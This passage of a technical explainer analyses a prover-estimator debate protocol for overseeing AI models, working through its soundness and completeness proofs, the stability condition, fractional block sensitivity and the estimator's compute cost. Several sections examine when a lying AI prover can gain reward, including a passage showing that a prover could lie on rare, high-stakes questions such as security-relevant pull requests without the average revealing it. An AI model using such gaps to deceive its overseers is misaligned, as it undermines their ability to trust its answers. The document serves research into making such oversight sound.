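The new roles are also asymmetric, whereas earlier researchers wanted symmetry. Barnes and colleagues had both debaters move at the same time, each making their own case and attacking the other's, because they worried that one side might gain an advantage by speaking first or setting the terms of the argument. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors recommend unequal roles because, on an open-ended task such as writing software, somebody has to propose a solution before anyone can assess it.

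Bob's job is easier, but he cannot make arguments. In the earlier pull-request example, the reviewing AI won by bringing up a new fact about the library version in production, which Bob could not do. He can give a low probability to the subclaim that the library function behaves as documented, but Alice decides whether to take up that subclaim and what evidence to offer for it. The 2026 paper lists the lack of argument and counterargument among the protocol's limitations.

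## Why a lying prover gains nothing on average

Suppose a pull request changes five functions, and Alice answers that it works, even though a failed test has shown that exactly one of them is broken. Neither Alice nor Bob can tell which one. Alice splits her claim into five subclaims, one per function, under the AND rule. The tree has a single level to keep the example short, so the judge can check any subclaim directly.

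As with the five intervals for RSA-2048, Bob gives the top claim a probability of 0 and spreads the blame evenly, so each function has a 0.8 chance of being correct. Alice picks a function and makes her call:

| Alice's call | Function correct (probability 0.8) | Function broken (probability 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0.16 − 0.16 = 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
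| Too high | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0.16 − 0.16 = 0 |

In such cases, Alice can guess the direction of Bob's errors much more accurately than a coin flip, contrary to what Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote, since "too low" is correct four times in five. She still breaks even, because she gains 0.2 when she is right and loses 0.8 when she is wrong.

Alice can't gain on average only because Bob's probabilities reflect that he doesn't know which function is broken. Suppose he guessed instead that the third function was broken, and gave it a probability of 0 of being correct and the others 1. Alice could pick the third function and call "too low". Four times in five the function would be correct and she would gain 1. When it was broken, Bob's 0 would be right and she would lose nothing, so she would gain 0.8 on average.

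A deeper tree doesn't help Alice. Suppose that each function splits into five blocks of code, and so on for four levels, with a single bad leaf among 625. Bob's estimate for the part that Alice picks rises from 0.8 to 0.96, 0.992 and 0.9984. His tables agree with each other at every level, so she gains nothing on average from the consistency checks. At the bottom, if she says "too low", she gains 0.0016 in 624 cases out of 625 and loses 0.9984 in the other, which averages to zero. Under the older rules, she won 624 debates out of 625 with the same kind of argument.

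Suppose Alice has a feel for bad code, and the function she picks is broken 30% of the time instead of 20%. Calling "too high" then earns her 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.1 on average. Bob can remove this gain by lowering his estimate for that function to 0.7, but he has to know which one she will pick. The theory therefore lets him use her strategy to work out which function she would choose from a given table and what she would call. When he changes the table, she may choose differently, so he has to check again. The soundness proof shows that a limited number of these corrections is enough, whatever Alice's strategy is.

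A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics.

### Estimates that pass for the truth

Bob's estimate of 0.8 protects him because Alice cannot exploit the error in it. The proof makes this precise with a definition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), a paper about predictors in general. For example, a predictor might give each patient a probability of recovery. A test is given a patient's details and an outcome, which is either the real one or one drawn at random using the predicted probability. If no test in an agreed collection behaves noticeably differently in the two cases, the predictions are as good as the truth for anyone limited to those tests.

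In the debate, Bob is the predictor. Let *x* be the question together with the subclaims in play, *z* a combination of truth values for the subclaims, and *h(x)* Bob's table of probabilities. A test *f* takes all three and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob's estimates are indistinguishable from the truth, up to a margin delta, if every test *f* in the collection satisfies

```
| average of f(x, z, h(x)) with z the true answers
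  − average of f(x, z, h(x)) with z drawn from h(x) |  <  delta
```

Both averages are taken over questions drawn from a fixed distribution. The collection contains every test that a small circuit can compute with a few queries to Alice's strategy. One such test determines which subclaim Alice would pick and what she would call, then computes her reward.

The test must take Bob's table as input, because Alice sees the table before she chooses. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of what goes wrong if the test doesn't. Everyone's outcome is a fair coin flip, but a predictor gives half the people a probability of 0 and the other half a probability of 1. Overall it predicts that half the outcomes will be positive, which is correct. If Bob made estimates like this, Alice could call "too high" on every 1 and "too low"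 on every 0, and gain 0.5 on average.

### Correcting Bob one test at a time

To show that suitable estimates exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an algorithm that produces them:

1. Start with a Bob who gives every combination of truth values the same probability, 1/2^*q*.
2. Look for a test that separates his estimates from the truth by delta or more.
3. If there is one, shift his estimates a little in the direction that the test favours. Adjust the results so that they are still probabilities, and go back to step 2.
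4. If there is none, stop.

Take claims of the form "this function is correct". Suppose that half the functions are short and half are long, and that 90% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones are correct. Alice can tell short functions from long ones but knows nothing else about them. With conveniently large corrections, the algorithm goes like this:

| Stage | Bob's estimate, short | Bob's estimate, long | Calls that beat him | Average gain |
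|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | "Too low" for all | 0.25 |
| After one correction | 0.75 | 0.75 | "Too low" for short, "too high" for long | 0.15 |
| After two corrections | 0.9 | 0.6 | None | 0 |

Bob ends up assigning 0.9 to a short function even when it is broken. He has learned everything Alice could use against him and nothing more, so he never had to learn to find bugs.

In general Alice's strategy may be enormously complicated, and it isn't obvious that the corrections ever end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that they do by treating them as online gradient descent, a standard method for making a series of choices when an adversary picks the penalty for each choice after seeing it. The method comes with a bound on regret, which is the average penalty paid minus the average penalty of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Here the penalty at each step is the amount by which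 the current test separates Bob's estimates from the truth. The truth itself would never pay a penalty, so the regret is simply Bob's average penalty. After *T* steps it is at most

```
3 × √(2^q) / √T
```

But the algorithm only takes a step when the penalty is at least delta, so the average penalty is also at least delta. *T* is therefore at most 9 × 2^*q* / delta².

The average squared distance between Bob's tables and the truth starts below 1. With a well-chosen step size, each correction reduces this distance by at least delta²/2^*q*. It can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is bounded.

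Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose their algorithm because its bound does not depend on the number of possible questions or the size of Alice's strategy. An existing algorithm needs computation that grows more slowly with the number of combinations, but that computation also grows with the size of the debaters, which for a neural network is roughly the number of weights.

Bob's finished strategy is a record of all the corrections. Given a new question, he starts from equal probabilities and applies the corrections in order, consulting Alice's strategy for each one. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe this construction as playing Alice against herself.

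The algorithm cannot be run, because step 2 compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, and anyone who had those would not need a debate. In the table above, for example, somebody had to know that 90% of the short functions were correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the true answers are available only with exponential computing power. They use the algorithm to prove that a small circuit for Bob exists, which can be done without finding the circuit. Whether training finds such an estimator is an empirical question.

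The construction first fixes Alice and the distribution of questions, then produces a Bob to match them. If Alice changes her strategy, she may be able to exploit gaps in the old Bob. The proof supplies a new Bob in that case, but it does not supply one Bob who is safe against every Alice.

### From one round to the whole debate

The full proof builds Bob's strategy from the top of the tree down, because the claims in each round depend on both players' earlier moves. It then bounds Alice's average reward in each part of the debate.

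In the opening, one of the tests that Bob's estimates pass checks whether the draw matches Alice's answer. Her average reward therefore differs by less than delta from what it would be if the verifier compared her answer with the right answer instead of the draw.

For each round between the opening and the judge's verdict, the argument has three steps:

1. Alice's reward is again one of the tests, this time of Bob's new table, so replacing the draw with the true answers changes the average by less than delta.
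2. When the aggregation rule receives true answers, it returns the true answer to the claim above. Alice's reward is now the stake × her call × (the truth − Bob's earlier estimate).
3. Bob's earlier estimate came from his table in the previous round. Alice's choice of that subclaim, together with her call, is a test of that table too. Her average is therefore below delta.

Each of these rounds is worth less than 2 × delta to Alice. In round 0 the judge's verdict replaces the draw, so only the last step is needed. This uses the rule that the lines Alice shows the judge must all come from a single argument. Without that rule, the verdict might not match the truth that Bob imitates in his estimates.

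By making delta small enough, Bob can keep the sum of all these leftovers below any number he likes, called eta. This gives the soundness theorem. For every strategy that Alice can use, there is an estimator of limited size for which

```
Alice's average reward  ≤  P(her answer is correct) / rho^(d+1)  +  eta
```

With rho = 2 and *d* = 4, rho^(*d*+1) is 32. An honest Alice with a stable argument can secure 1/32. An Alice who answers correctly 60% of the time earns at most 0.6/32 + eta. One who always lies earns at most eta, so defending a false answer after the opening adds almost nothing.

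The same bound applies however fragile or obscure a decomposition Alice chooses.

### An average over questions

"On average" covers two kinds of chance, the verifier's random draws and the choice of question. Debating the same question many times evens out only the random draws.

In the five-function example, suppose Alice always picks the third function and calls "too low". Over 100 such pull requests, the third function is correct in about 80 and broken in about 20, so she gains 80 × 0.2 = 16 and loses 20 × 0.8 = 16. But if a developer ran the debate a thousand times on any one of the 80 pull requests where the third function is correct, she would gain 0.2 every time while defending a false claim.

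Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the payoff as imperfectly correlated with correctness, and do not claim that the judge can tell who is right on every question. They aim to give a model in training a reason to be honest across all the questions it sees. They believe, but have not proved, that this kind of analysis can guarantee only an average result. A later protocol offers worst-case guarantees under different conditions.

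The averaging also leaves room for rare lies. Let eta be 1% of the honest reward, or 0.01/32. An Alice who answers correctly on 99% of questions and lies on the rest then has an upper bound of

0.99/32 + 0.01/32 = 1/32,

which is exactly what an honest Alice can secure. The theorem therefore cannot rule out that she lies on one question in a hundred at no cost. If those were the questions that mattered most, such as the few pull requests that touch a security system, the average would not reveal it. A smaller eta narrows the gap, but it makes Bob more expensive.

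### How much computing Bob needs

Brown-Cohen and Irving write that Bob can refute dishonest arguments with "comparable compute". The theorem bounds the size of his circuit by a constant times

```
q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / eta²
```

gates, where *n* is the length of the question in bits and each gate may consult Alice's strategy once. If Alice is a language model, consulting her strategy means running the model.

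Take five subclaims per claim, four levels, rho = 2 and eta = 0.01/32. Leaving out the constant, this comes to

5 × 32,768 × *n* × 16 / (0.01/32)² ≈ 2.7 × 10¹³ × *n*.

For a question of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, Bob might have to run Alice's model 2.7 × 10¹⁶ times, which is not comparable in the everyday sense. The entire tree has only 625 leaves.

Bob needs a multiple of Alice's compute, and that multiple does not depend on how hard her subclaims are. Under the older rules, she could choose subclaims that forced him to factor RSA-2048. Now, if the shape of the tree and eta stay fixed, his compute relative to hers grows only in proportion to the length of the question.

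Larger problems usually need deeper trees, though, and eta has to shrink along with the honest reward of 1/rho^(*d*+1), or the leftovers would outweigh it. Since the bound divides by eta², Bob's size grows like rho^(2*d*), while the number of leaves in the full argument grows like *q*^*d*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that debate beats writing out the full argument when rho is much smaller than *q*. By their bound, this requires rho² to be smaller than *q*. With *q* = 5 and rho = 2, the condition just holds, because 4^*d* grows more slowly than 5^*d*. But even without the factor *n*, and counting one gate as one leaf, the bound drops below the number of leaves only once the tree has 146 levels and about 10¹⁰² leaves.

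These figures come from an upper bound, and the true requirement may be far lower. Two of the factors look avoidable. The proof multiplies by an extra 2^*q* for writing out Bob's whole table, although the correction procedure already computes it. The proof also allows the same leftover in every round, although the early rounds have much smaller stakes. If rho is at least 2, the leftovers, each weighted by its stake, add up to less than 3 × delta at any depth, and the factor *d*² disappears. Without these two factors, the example needs about 5 × 10¹⁰ × *n* gates, which is still far too many to build.

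The opening example is more hopeful, because Bob only had to divide 1 by 5 to handle five functions with one hidden bug. The bound is much larger because it has to cover a worst-case Alice, with a Bob who replays billions of corrections one after another. A trained network could learn shortcuts like the division directly, and might need no more computing power than Alice. The theorem is not evidence for or against this.

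In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the debate safety case, asked Barnes whether her reservation was that a proof that small circuits exist might be too weak to matter in practice. She replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem for completeness, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

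### Whether a much smaller Bob is possible

Nobody has proved a matching lower bound, which would show that Bob must be large for some Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to look for one. The first is fine-grained complexity, which assumes that a few well-studied problems have no algorithms faster than those already known and works out what else must then be slow. The second is to treat strategies as black boxes and count how often Bob has to query them.

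The fine-grained route can no longer start from its usual hypotheses. One was the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula with *n* variables. According to SETH, when the clauses are long enough, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2^*n* assignments. OpenAI's AI refuted SETH in October 2026. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm also refutes the weaker hypothesis that the problem takes exponential time at all. He adds that the lower bounds derived from these hypotheses have lost their support but are not necessarily false.

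Two other common assumptions were refuted at about the same time. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, reports in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic found slightly faster algorithms for the problems they concern. One of these problems, 3SUM, asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Theorists had conjectured that the time required grows essentially as *n*², but the new algorithm takes about *n*^1.9992. Gasarch suggests using weaker conjectures instead, for instance that no algorithm is faster than *n*^1.5. A lower bound for Bob could rest on one of those, but it would probably be weaker too.

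None of this reduces the computation needed to run Bob. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the new algorithm for logical formulas is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

The black-box approach needs no such conjectures, and cryptographers have already used it on a closely related problem. A few bits of information about a secret leak out, and a simulator has to produce fake bits that a given collection of tests cannot distinguish from the real ones. This is nearly Bob's task if the secret is Alice's question and the leaked bits are the true answers to her *q* subclaims. Chen, Chung and Liao (2018), in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, built a simulator about 2^*q*/delta² times as complex as the tests it has to fool. They also proved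 that a simulator that uses the tests only as black boxes cannot be smaller, up to logarithmic factors. Dwork and colleagues extended the lower bound to predictors and concluded that no small predictor can fool all tests of polynomial size.

In the example with five subclaims and four levels, the published proof sets delta to eta/9, which makes 2^*q*/delta² about 2.7 × 10¹⁰. So careless counting alone does not explain a multiple in the tens of billions for the general task. This multiple is not a lower bound for debate, because Bob has to pass only the tests that someone could build from one particular Alice, and a trained Bob can learn patterns in how she argues that no black-box simulator could use.

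## What it means for an argument to be stable

Now suppose all five functions in the pull request work, and Alice truthfully says so. Bob can still give her claim a probability of 0 and each function a 0.8 chance of being correct, just as he did when one of them was broken. His estimate for the whole pull request is off by 1, the largest possible error, but his estimate for each function is off by only 0.2.

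A majority vote makes this harder for Bob. If four of five studies support a drug, he can reject the drug outright only if at least two of those four fail in every combination he considers possible. His average probability for the four studies then has to fall from 1 to 0.5. Stability measures this difference between arguments by comparing how wrong Bob can be about a claim with how wrong he has to be about its subclaims.

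### The definition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability for a single step of an argument, which consists of a claim, its *q* subclaims and the aggregation rule. Let *z\** be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let *z* be a combination of answers that the program draws from Bob's table. The step is stable with a given rho if every table that Bob could write satisfies

```
P( M_D(z) ≠ M_D(z*) )  ≤  rho × e

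where e is the largest of P( z_i ≠ z*_i ) over the q subclaims
```

The left side is the probability that the draw gives the wrong verdict on the claim. On the right, *e* is Bob's largest error in any marginal probability. For example, if a subclaim is true and he gives it probability 0.8, his error on it is 0.2. The draw therefore gives the wrong verdict with probability at most rho × *e*.

The condition limits Bob's error on each subclaim but not how he combines the errors. In the five-function example, he makes exactly one function fail in every combination, so the verdict is always wrong although *e* is only 0.2. This step therefore has a rho of at least 5.

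The same limit has to hold wherever a claim in the tree splits, and errors can grow by a factor of rho at each level. In the drug example with five studies and five hospitals per study, rho is 2 at both levels. If Bob is off by 0.1 on each hospital, he can be off by 0.2 on each study and by 0.4 on the drug. Over *d* levels, an error of *e* at the bottom can grow to rho^*d* × *e* at the top.

### Wide margins and close votes

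For a majority vote, rho comes from a short counting argument. Suppose that *t* subclaims are true and at least *m* of them would have to be false to flip the verdict. Every draw that flips the verdict then makes at least *m* true subclaims false. The average number of true subclaims that a draw makes false is therefore at least *m* × P(verdict flips). That average is also the sum of Bob's errors on the *t* true subclaims, which is at most *t* × *e*. So

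P(verdict flips) ≤ (*t* / *m*) × *e*.

Bob can reach this limit by picking *m* of the true subclaims at random and making them all false together. Rho is therefore exactly *t*/*m*. The same count works for AND, and for any rule that requires a minimum number of true subclaims:

| Argument | True subclaims | How many must flip | rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 4 of 5 true | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Majority, 6 of 9 true | 6 | 2 | 3 |
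| Majority, 66 of 99 true | 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority, 55 of 99 true | 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 true | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| At least 7 of 10 needed, all 10 true | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| AND, all 5 true | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Li and colleagues use the example of a large literature in which two thirds of the papers support a claim. A sixth of all the papers would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so rho is (2/3) / (1/6) = 4. Rho is nearly the same for 99 papers as for 9,999, because it depends on the margin of the vote and hardly at all on the number of papers. If only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one wrong paper is enough to overturn the majority.

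If the claim is false, the count uses the false subclaims instead. In the drug example, patients in study 5 did better in only one of the five hospitals. Two of the other four results would have to be reversed for the study to support the drug, so rho is again 2.

Suppose one of the five functions is broken, so the AND claim is false. Bob can get the verdict on the whole pull request wrong only in combinations where he is wrong about that function. His error on the pull request therefore can't exceed his error on the broken function, and rho is 1. That makes "this program has a bug" a much more stable conclusion than "this program has no bugs". But the tree may also contain true AND claims about the parts that work, and the stability condition applies to those too.

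When all *q* subclaims of an AND are true, rho is *q*, its largest possible value. Errors can then grow by a factor of *q*^*d* over the tree, which is also the number of leaves, so debate saves no work over searching the whole tree. Splitting a computation into halves, the natural way to check it, has this problem. For a run of a million steps, which takes 20 levels, an honest Alice can secure a reward of 1/2²¹, or about one in two million. By contrast, a tree with three levels of 66-to-33 votes has 970,299 leaves, but rho^*d* is only about 59.

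Alice can't make an AND argument stable by replacing the AND with a majority vote, because the aggregation rule has to return the correct answer, and a program with three working functions and two broken ones doesn't work. She needs different subclaims, such as ten tests that overlap so much that any seven would show whether the program works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an honest prover needs only one stable decomposition. The same claim may have many unstable ones, and training should teach her to avoid them because they earn less reward.

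Both players know rho before the debate starts, although its true value depends on answers nobody has checked yet. For a large literature, setting rho to 4 assumes that the papers will split at least two to one. If only 55 of 99 papers support the drug, the completeness guarantee doesn't cover Alice, even if she is right and knows every answer.

Wide votes also create a problem for Bob, whose table for 99 subclaims has 2⁹⁹ rows, about 6 × 10²⁹. A trained estimator might not need the full table, for instance if it tracks only how many papers are likely to fail. Even then, at least 55 of the 99 papers have to support the drug, because rho² must be smaller than *q*.

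### Is it reasonable to reject fragile arguments?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. Researchers leave out one study at a time and check how much the conclusion changes. The 50-to-49 vote would fail this check, because removing one supporter leaves a 49-to-49 tie. A four-to-one vote would pass, because removing any one supporter still leaves a majority of three to one. Rho also accounts for the possibility that two studies might fail together.

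Li and colleagues argue that one should be very suspicious of an argument that is highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence and also relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step. If reviewers misjudge even one paper in fifty, a 50-to-49 vote is very little evidence for either side. Their reasoning is less convincing for a long calculation, where every step is exact and one wrong step should change the verdict. There is no reason to doubt a correct proof just because it is fragile in this sense.

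### Fractional block sensitivity

The smallest rho for which a step is stable is known as fractional block sensitivity in query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. Its definition starts with sensitive blocks, which are sets of subclaims where reversing all the answers at once changes the verdict.

The next step is to give every sensitive block *B* a weight *w_B*. For each subclaim, the weights of all the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible:

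```
maximise     the sum of w_B over all sensitive blocks B

subject to   w_B ≥ 0 for every sensitive block B
             the sum of w_B over the blocks containing i  ≤  1,
             for every subclaim i
```

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising one sum while keeping other sums within limits. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes it as a packing problem, like fitting as much as possible into containers of fixed size. Each subclaim is a container with room for one unit, and a block takes up room in every subclaim it includes.

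For five studies of which the first four support the drug, one can solve the program by hand:

1. Find the sensitive blocks. Reversing studies 1 and 2 leaves only two supporters, so {1, 2} is sensitive. The block {1, 2, 5} is not, because study 5 then supports the drug and there are still three supporters. There are 16 sensitive blocks in all, and each contains at least two of the first four studies.
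2. Give {1, 2} a weight of 1, {3, 4} a weight of 1 and all the others 0. No study carries more than 1, so these weights are allowed. The total is 2.
3. Check that no other choice does better. The first four studies have room for four units between them. Every unit of weight takes up at least two of those, so the total can't exceed 2.

Fractional block sensitivity is therefore 2, the same as the rho from the counting argument.

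The solution also shows how Bob can mislead most efficiently. He multiplies each weight by *e* = 0.1, then says that studies 1 and 2 fail together with probability 0.1, that studies 3 and 4 fail together with probability 0.1, and that all his answers are correct the rest of the time. Each of the four marginals is off by 0.1, and the verdict is wrong 20% of the time.

We can also convert any table into values for the linear program. For each sensitive block, we divide the probability that Bob is wrong about exactly the subclaims in that block by *e*. These values satisfy the program's limits and add up to P(verdict flips) / *e*. No table can therefore make that ratio larger than the program's optimum, and the best table reaches it. This makes the optimum the smallest rho for which the step is stable, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe in the 2026 revision.

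In some cases the weights have to be fractions. If all five studies support the drug, three have to fail before the majority flips, and any two groups of three share at least one study. With whole-number weights, only one group can have a weight of 1, so the total is 1. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) notes that restricting the weights to whole numbers gives an older measure, ordinary block sensitivity. With fractions, each of the ten groups of three can have a weight of 1/6. Every study belongs to six groups, so the weights on each study add up to exactly 1. The total over all ten groups is 10/6, or 5/3, which matches the counting argument.

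Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit the measure to Tal and, independently, to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. Up to a constant factor, it equals randomized certificate complexity, which Scott Aaronson had introduced earlier. That quantity is closely tied to how much a checker that can make random choices must read to verify an untrusted proof. The judge in a debate faces the same problem. A later debate protocol uses the dual of the linear program, a companion problem with the same optimum, to decide which subclaim to examine.

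### The 2025 definition and its correction

Before the protocol was published, Buhl and colleagues informally described the assumption as saying that the computation behind the debate should not be sensitive to small variations in input probabilities. This description does not specify which probabilities, and the first published version of the protocol used the wrong ones.

The June 2025 condition limited Bob's errors in the conditional probabilities that the rules then asked him for. Write *p_i* for the correct conditional probability of subclaim *i* and *p'_i* for Bob's. For a fixed error size *e*, the condition was

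```
if    | p_i − p'_i | < e   for every subclaim i,
                           however the earlier subclaims turned out,

then  | P(M_D = true) under p  −  P(M_D = true) under p' |  <  rho × e,

with  0 < rho < 1
```

Because rho is below 1, errors must shrink as they move up the tree. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of an argument in which Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability and should then believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

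In a footnote to their July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that this definition caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin found and fixed the error. The corrected definition bounds changes in the marginal probabilities instead.

The two definitions differ in how they treat doubts that go together. Suppose all five studies support the drug and Bob gives each a 10% chance of being wrong. The effect on a majority vote depends on how he combines those doubts:

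| How the doubts combine | Probability that the majority flips |
|---|---|
| Each study fails independently | 0.9% |
| All five fail together or none do | 10% |
| A random three fail together or none do | 16.7% |

In the independent case, the majority flips when at least three studies fail, which happens with probability about 0.0086. In the last case, three studies fail together with probability 1/6. Each study is among the three in 3/5 of those failures, so its own chance of failing is 1/6 × 3/5 = 0.1, the same as in the independent case.

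All three tables have the same marginals, so Alice would see 90% next to every study, but their conditional probabilities are very different. In the last table, once study 1 has failed, study 2 has a 50% chance of failing too. The 2025 definition classed that as a large error and did not limit its effect on the verdict. With an *e* of 0.1, the worst case it covered was the independent one, for which rho is about 0.09. The 2026 definition covers all three tables, and its rho for this vote is 5/3.

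Doubts about different claims can be correlated for legitimate reasons. Five studies may share a dataset or a faulty instrument. If there is reason to suspect this, the estimator's probabilities should reflect that when one study is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

The middle row of the table also shows why rho can't be below 1 under the new definition. Suppose some change to an argument's subclaims flips the verdict. With probability *e*, Bob makes that whole change, and otherwise he gives the correct answers. None of his marginals is off by more than *e*, yet the verdict is wrong with probability *e*. So rho × *e* is at least *e*, and rho is at least 1. In the linear program, this corresponds to a single sensitive block with a weight of 1. The only exception is a rule that returns the same verdict whatever the subclaims are. Rho is then 0, but the subclaims are not evidence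 for anything.

Rho also can't exceed *q*, because each unit of weight takes up room in at least one subclaim and there are only *q* units of room. So rho is between 1 and *q* for every argument that depends on its subclaims.

Under the new definition, no argument can turn a 90% probability for each subclaim into a guaranteed 95% for the main claim, because that would require a rho of 1/2. Even when all five studies support the drug, a 90% probability for each guarantees only 83.3% for the majority. The 2025 paper's theorem about when arguments with a rho of 1/2 exist can't carry over in that form.

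The new definition also changed the stakes. In the 2025 protocol, each stake was 4 / (*e* × (1 − rho)) times the one before it. With *e* = 0.1 and the rho of 1/2 used in the main theorem, the factor was 80 per round. Under the new definition, the factor is only 2 for votes that split four to one among five studies.

Beth Barnes objected to the 2025 condition in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. As she understood it, the error in a claim had to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. This requirement would exclude every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that requires all its steps to be correct. The 2026 definition no longer excludes these arguments outright, but under it a proof of *q* steps has a rho of *q*. An honest prover's guaranteed reward for a long proof is then so small that Barnes's objection still holds in practice.

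She also wrote that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree provides evidence about who is dishonest. The revised definition makes part of this trade-off easy to calculate. Two levels with a rho of 4 can magnify errors by a factor of 16 (4²), as can four levels with a rho of 2 (2⁴). Each step can therefore be more fragile if the argument needs fewer levels.

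## Why an honest prover with a stable argument wins

An honest Alice earns at least 1/rho^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does, if her argument is stable and she knows the answer to every subclaim in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this using her strategy from the drug debate, in which she answers truthfully, says whether each of Bob's wrong estimates is too high or too low, and follows the subclaim where he is furthest off. This strategy earns her more when Bob lies than the 1/8 it earned her when he was honest.

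### A Bob who lies about a true claim

Take the drug debate again, with rho = 2, two levels, and stakes of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Four of the five studies support the drug, but this time Bob gives that conclusion a probability of only 0.2.

The lie helps Bob at first. The opening draw matches Alice's "yes" one time in five, so she earns 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.025 on average instead of 0.125, which leaves Bob 0.1 better off.

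In round 2, Alice calls "too low" and lists the five studies. To avoid a loss in this round, Bob needs a table that again makes the conclusion true in only 20% of draws. His table then gives the wrong verdict 80% of the time. Since rho is 2, he must be off by at least 0.8 / 2 = 0.4 on some study. He does best by giving each of the four supporting studies a probability of 0.6.

Alice picks one of those four and lists its hospitals. Bob now has to defend 0.6 for a study that does support the drug, so his new table must be wrong 40% of the time and off by at least 0.2 on some hospital. He gives the four favourable hospitals 0.8 each. Alice picks one, the judge confirms that patients there did better, and Bob loses 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2.

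He could also drop the lie earlier, or first make it worse:

| What Bob does | Opening | Round 2 | Round 1 | Round 0 | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies until the judge's verdict | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| Turns honest in round 1 | 0.025 | 0 | 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Turns honest in round 2 | 0.025 | 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Lowers the conclusion to 0 in round 2, then turns honest | 0.025 | 1/4 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.05 | 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0 | 0.225 |

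Alice ends with 0.225 every time, because Bob can at best halve his error from one level to the next, while the stake doubles. In the last row, she loses money in round 2 and wins it back in round 1. Bob does worse if he spreads his errors less carefully. For example, if he gave the four studies 0.5 each when 0.6 would have been enough, he would pay 0.25 when he turned honest in round 1.

### The general result

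Write *b_k* for Bob's error on the claim in round *k*, so that *b_d* is his error on the original question and *b_0* his error on the claim that reaches the judge. As before, *r* is 1/rho. Alice's average rewards are

```
Opening:                r^(d+1) × (1 − b_d)
Round k, from d to 1:   at least  r^k × (b_k − rho × b_(k−1))
Round 0:                b_0
```

The middle line uses stability. In round *k*, Alice earns the stake times the difference between Bob's old error, *b_k*, and the probability that his new table gives the wrong verdict. She always picks the subclaim where Bob's estimate is furthest off, so *b_(k−1)* is the largest marginal error in the new table. Stability then limits the probability of a wrong verdict to rho × *b_(k−1)*.

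Since *r^k* × rho is the same as *r^(k−1)*, most of the terms cancel when we add up the rounds. With two levels, the rounds after the opening give

(*r*²*b*₂ − *r b*₁) + (*r b*₁ − *b*₀) + *b*₀ = *r*²*b*₂.

With *d* levels, what remains is *r^d* × *b_d*. Adding the opening reward, Alice's total is at least

```
r^(d+1)  +  (r^d − r^(d+1)) × b_d
```

For the Bob above, this is 1/8 + (1/4 − 1/8) × 0.8 = 0.225. Compared with honest play, a lie changes Bob's payoff by at most (*r*^(*d*+1) − *r^d*) × *b_d*. This number is negative whenever rho is above 1, so his best reply to an honest Alice is to be honest too. If rho is exactly 1, lying neither helps nor hurts him. (The published proof has the wrong sign and index on the term for the judge's verdict, but it reaches the same result.)

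This gives the completeness theorem. Suppose that the decomposition is stable on all but a fraction gamma of questions, and A-provable on all but a fraction gamma. Then there is an Alice who, on all but a fraction 2 × gamma of the questions, earns at least 1/rho^(*d*+1) on average against every Bob, even one with unlimited computing power. The average is only over the verifier's random draws, so the guarantee applies to each of these questions separately. The soundness bound is weaker because it averages over questions and needs a Bob who has adapted to Alice.

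A-provability matters because Alice has to say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, whichever subclaim he gets wrong. Irving explained in a comment on his post with Brown-Cohen that stability alone is not enough, because one could rewrite almost any problem algebraically so that every claim had plenty of independent evidence, and turn that evidence into stability. Requiring that Alice can answer the resulting subclaims rules out such tricks.

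### What goes wrong without stability

Suppose a program has 625 blocks of code, all correct, and Alice honestly claims that it works. She splits her claim into five parts at each of four levels under the AND rule. The true rho of each step is 5, but the verifier has set the stakes for a rho of 2, so Alice should earn 1/32, or about 0.031.

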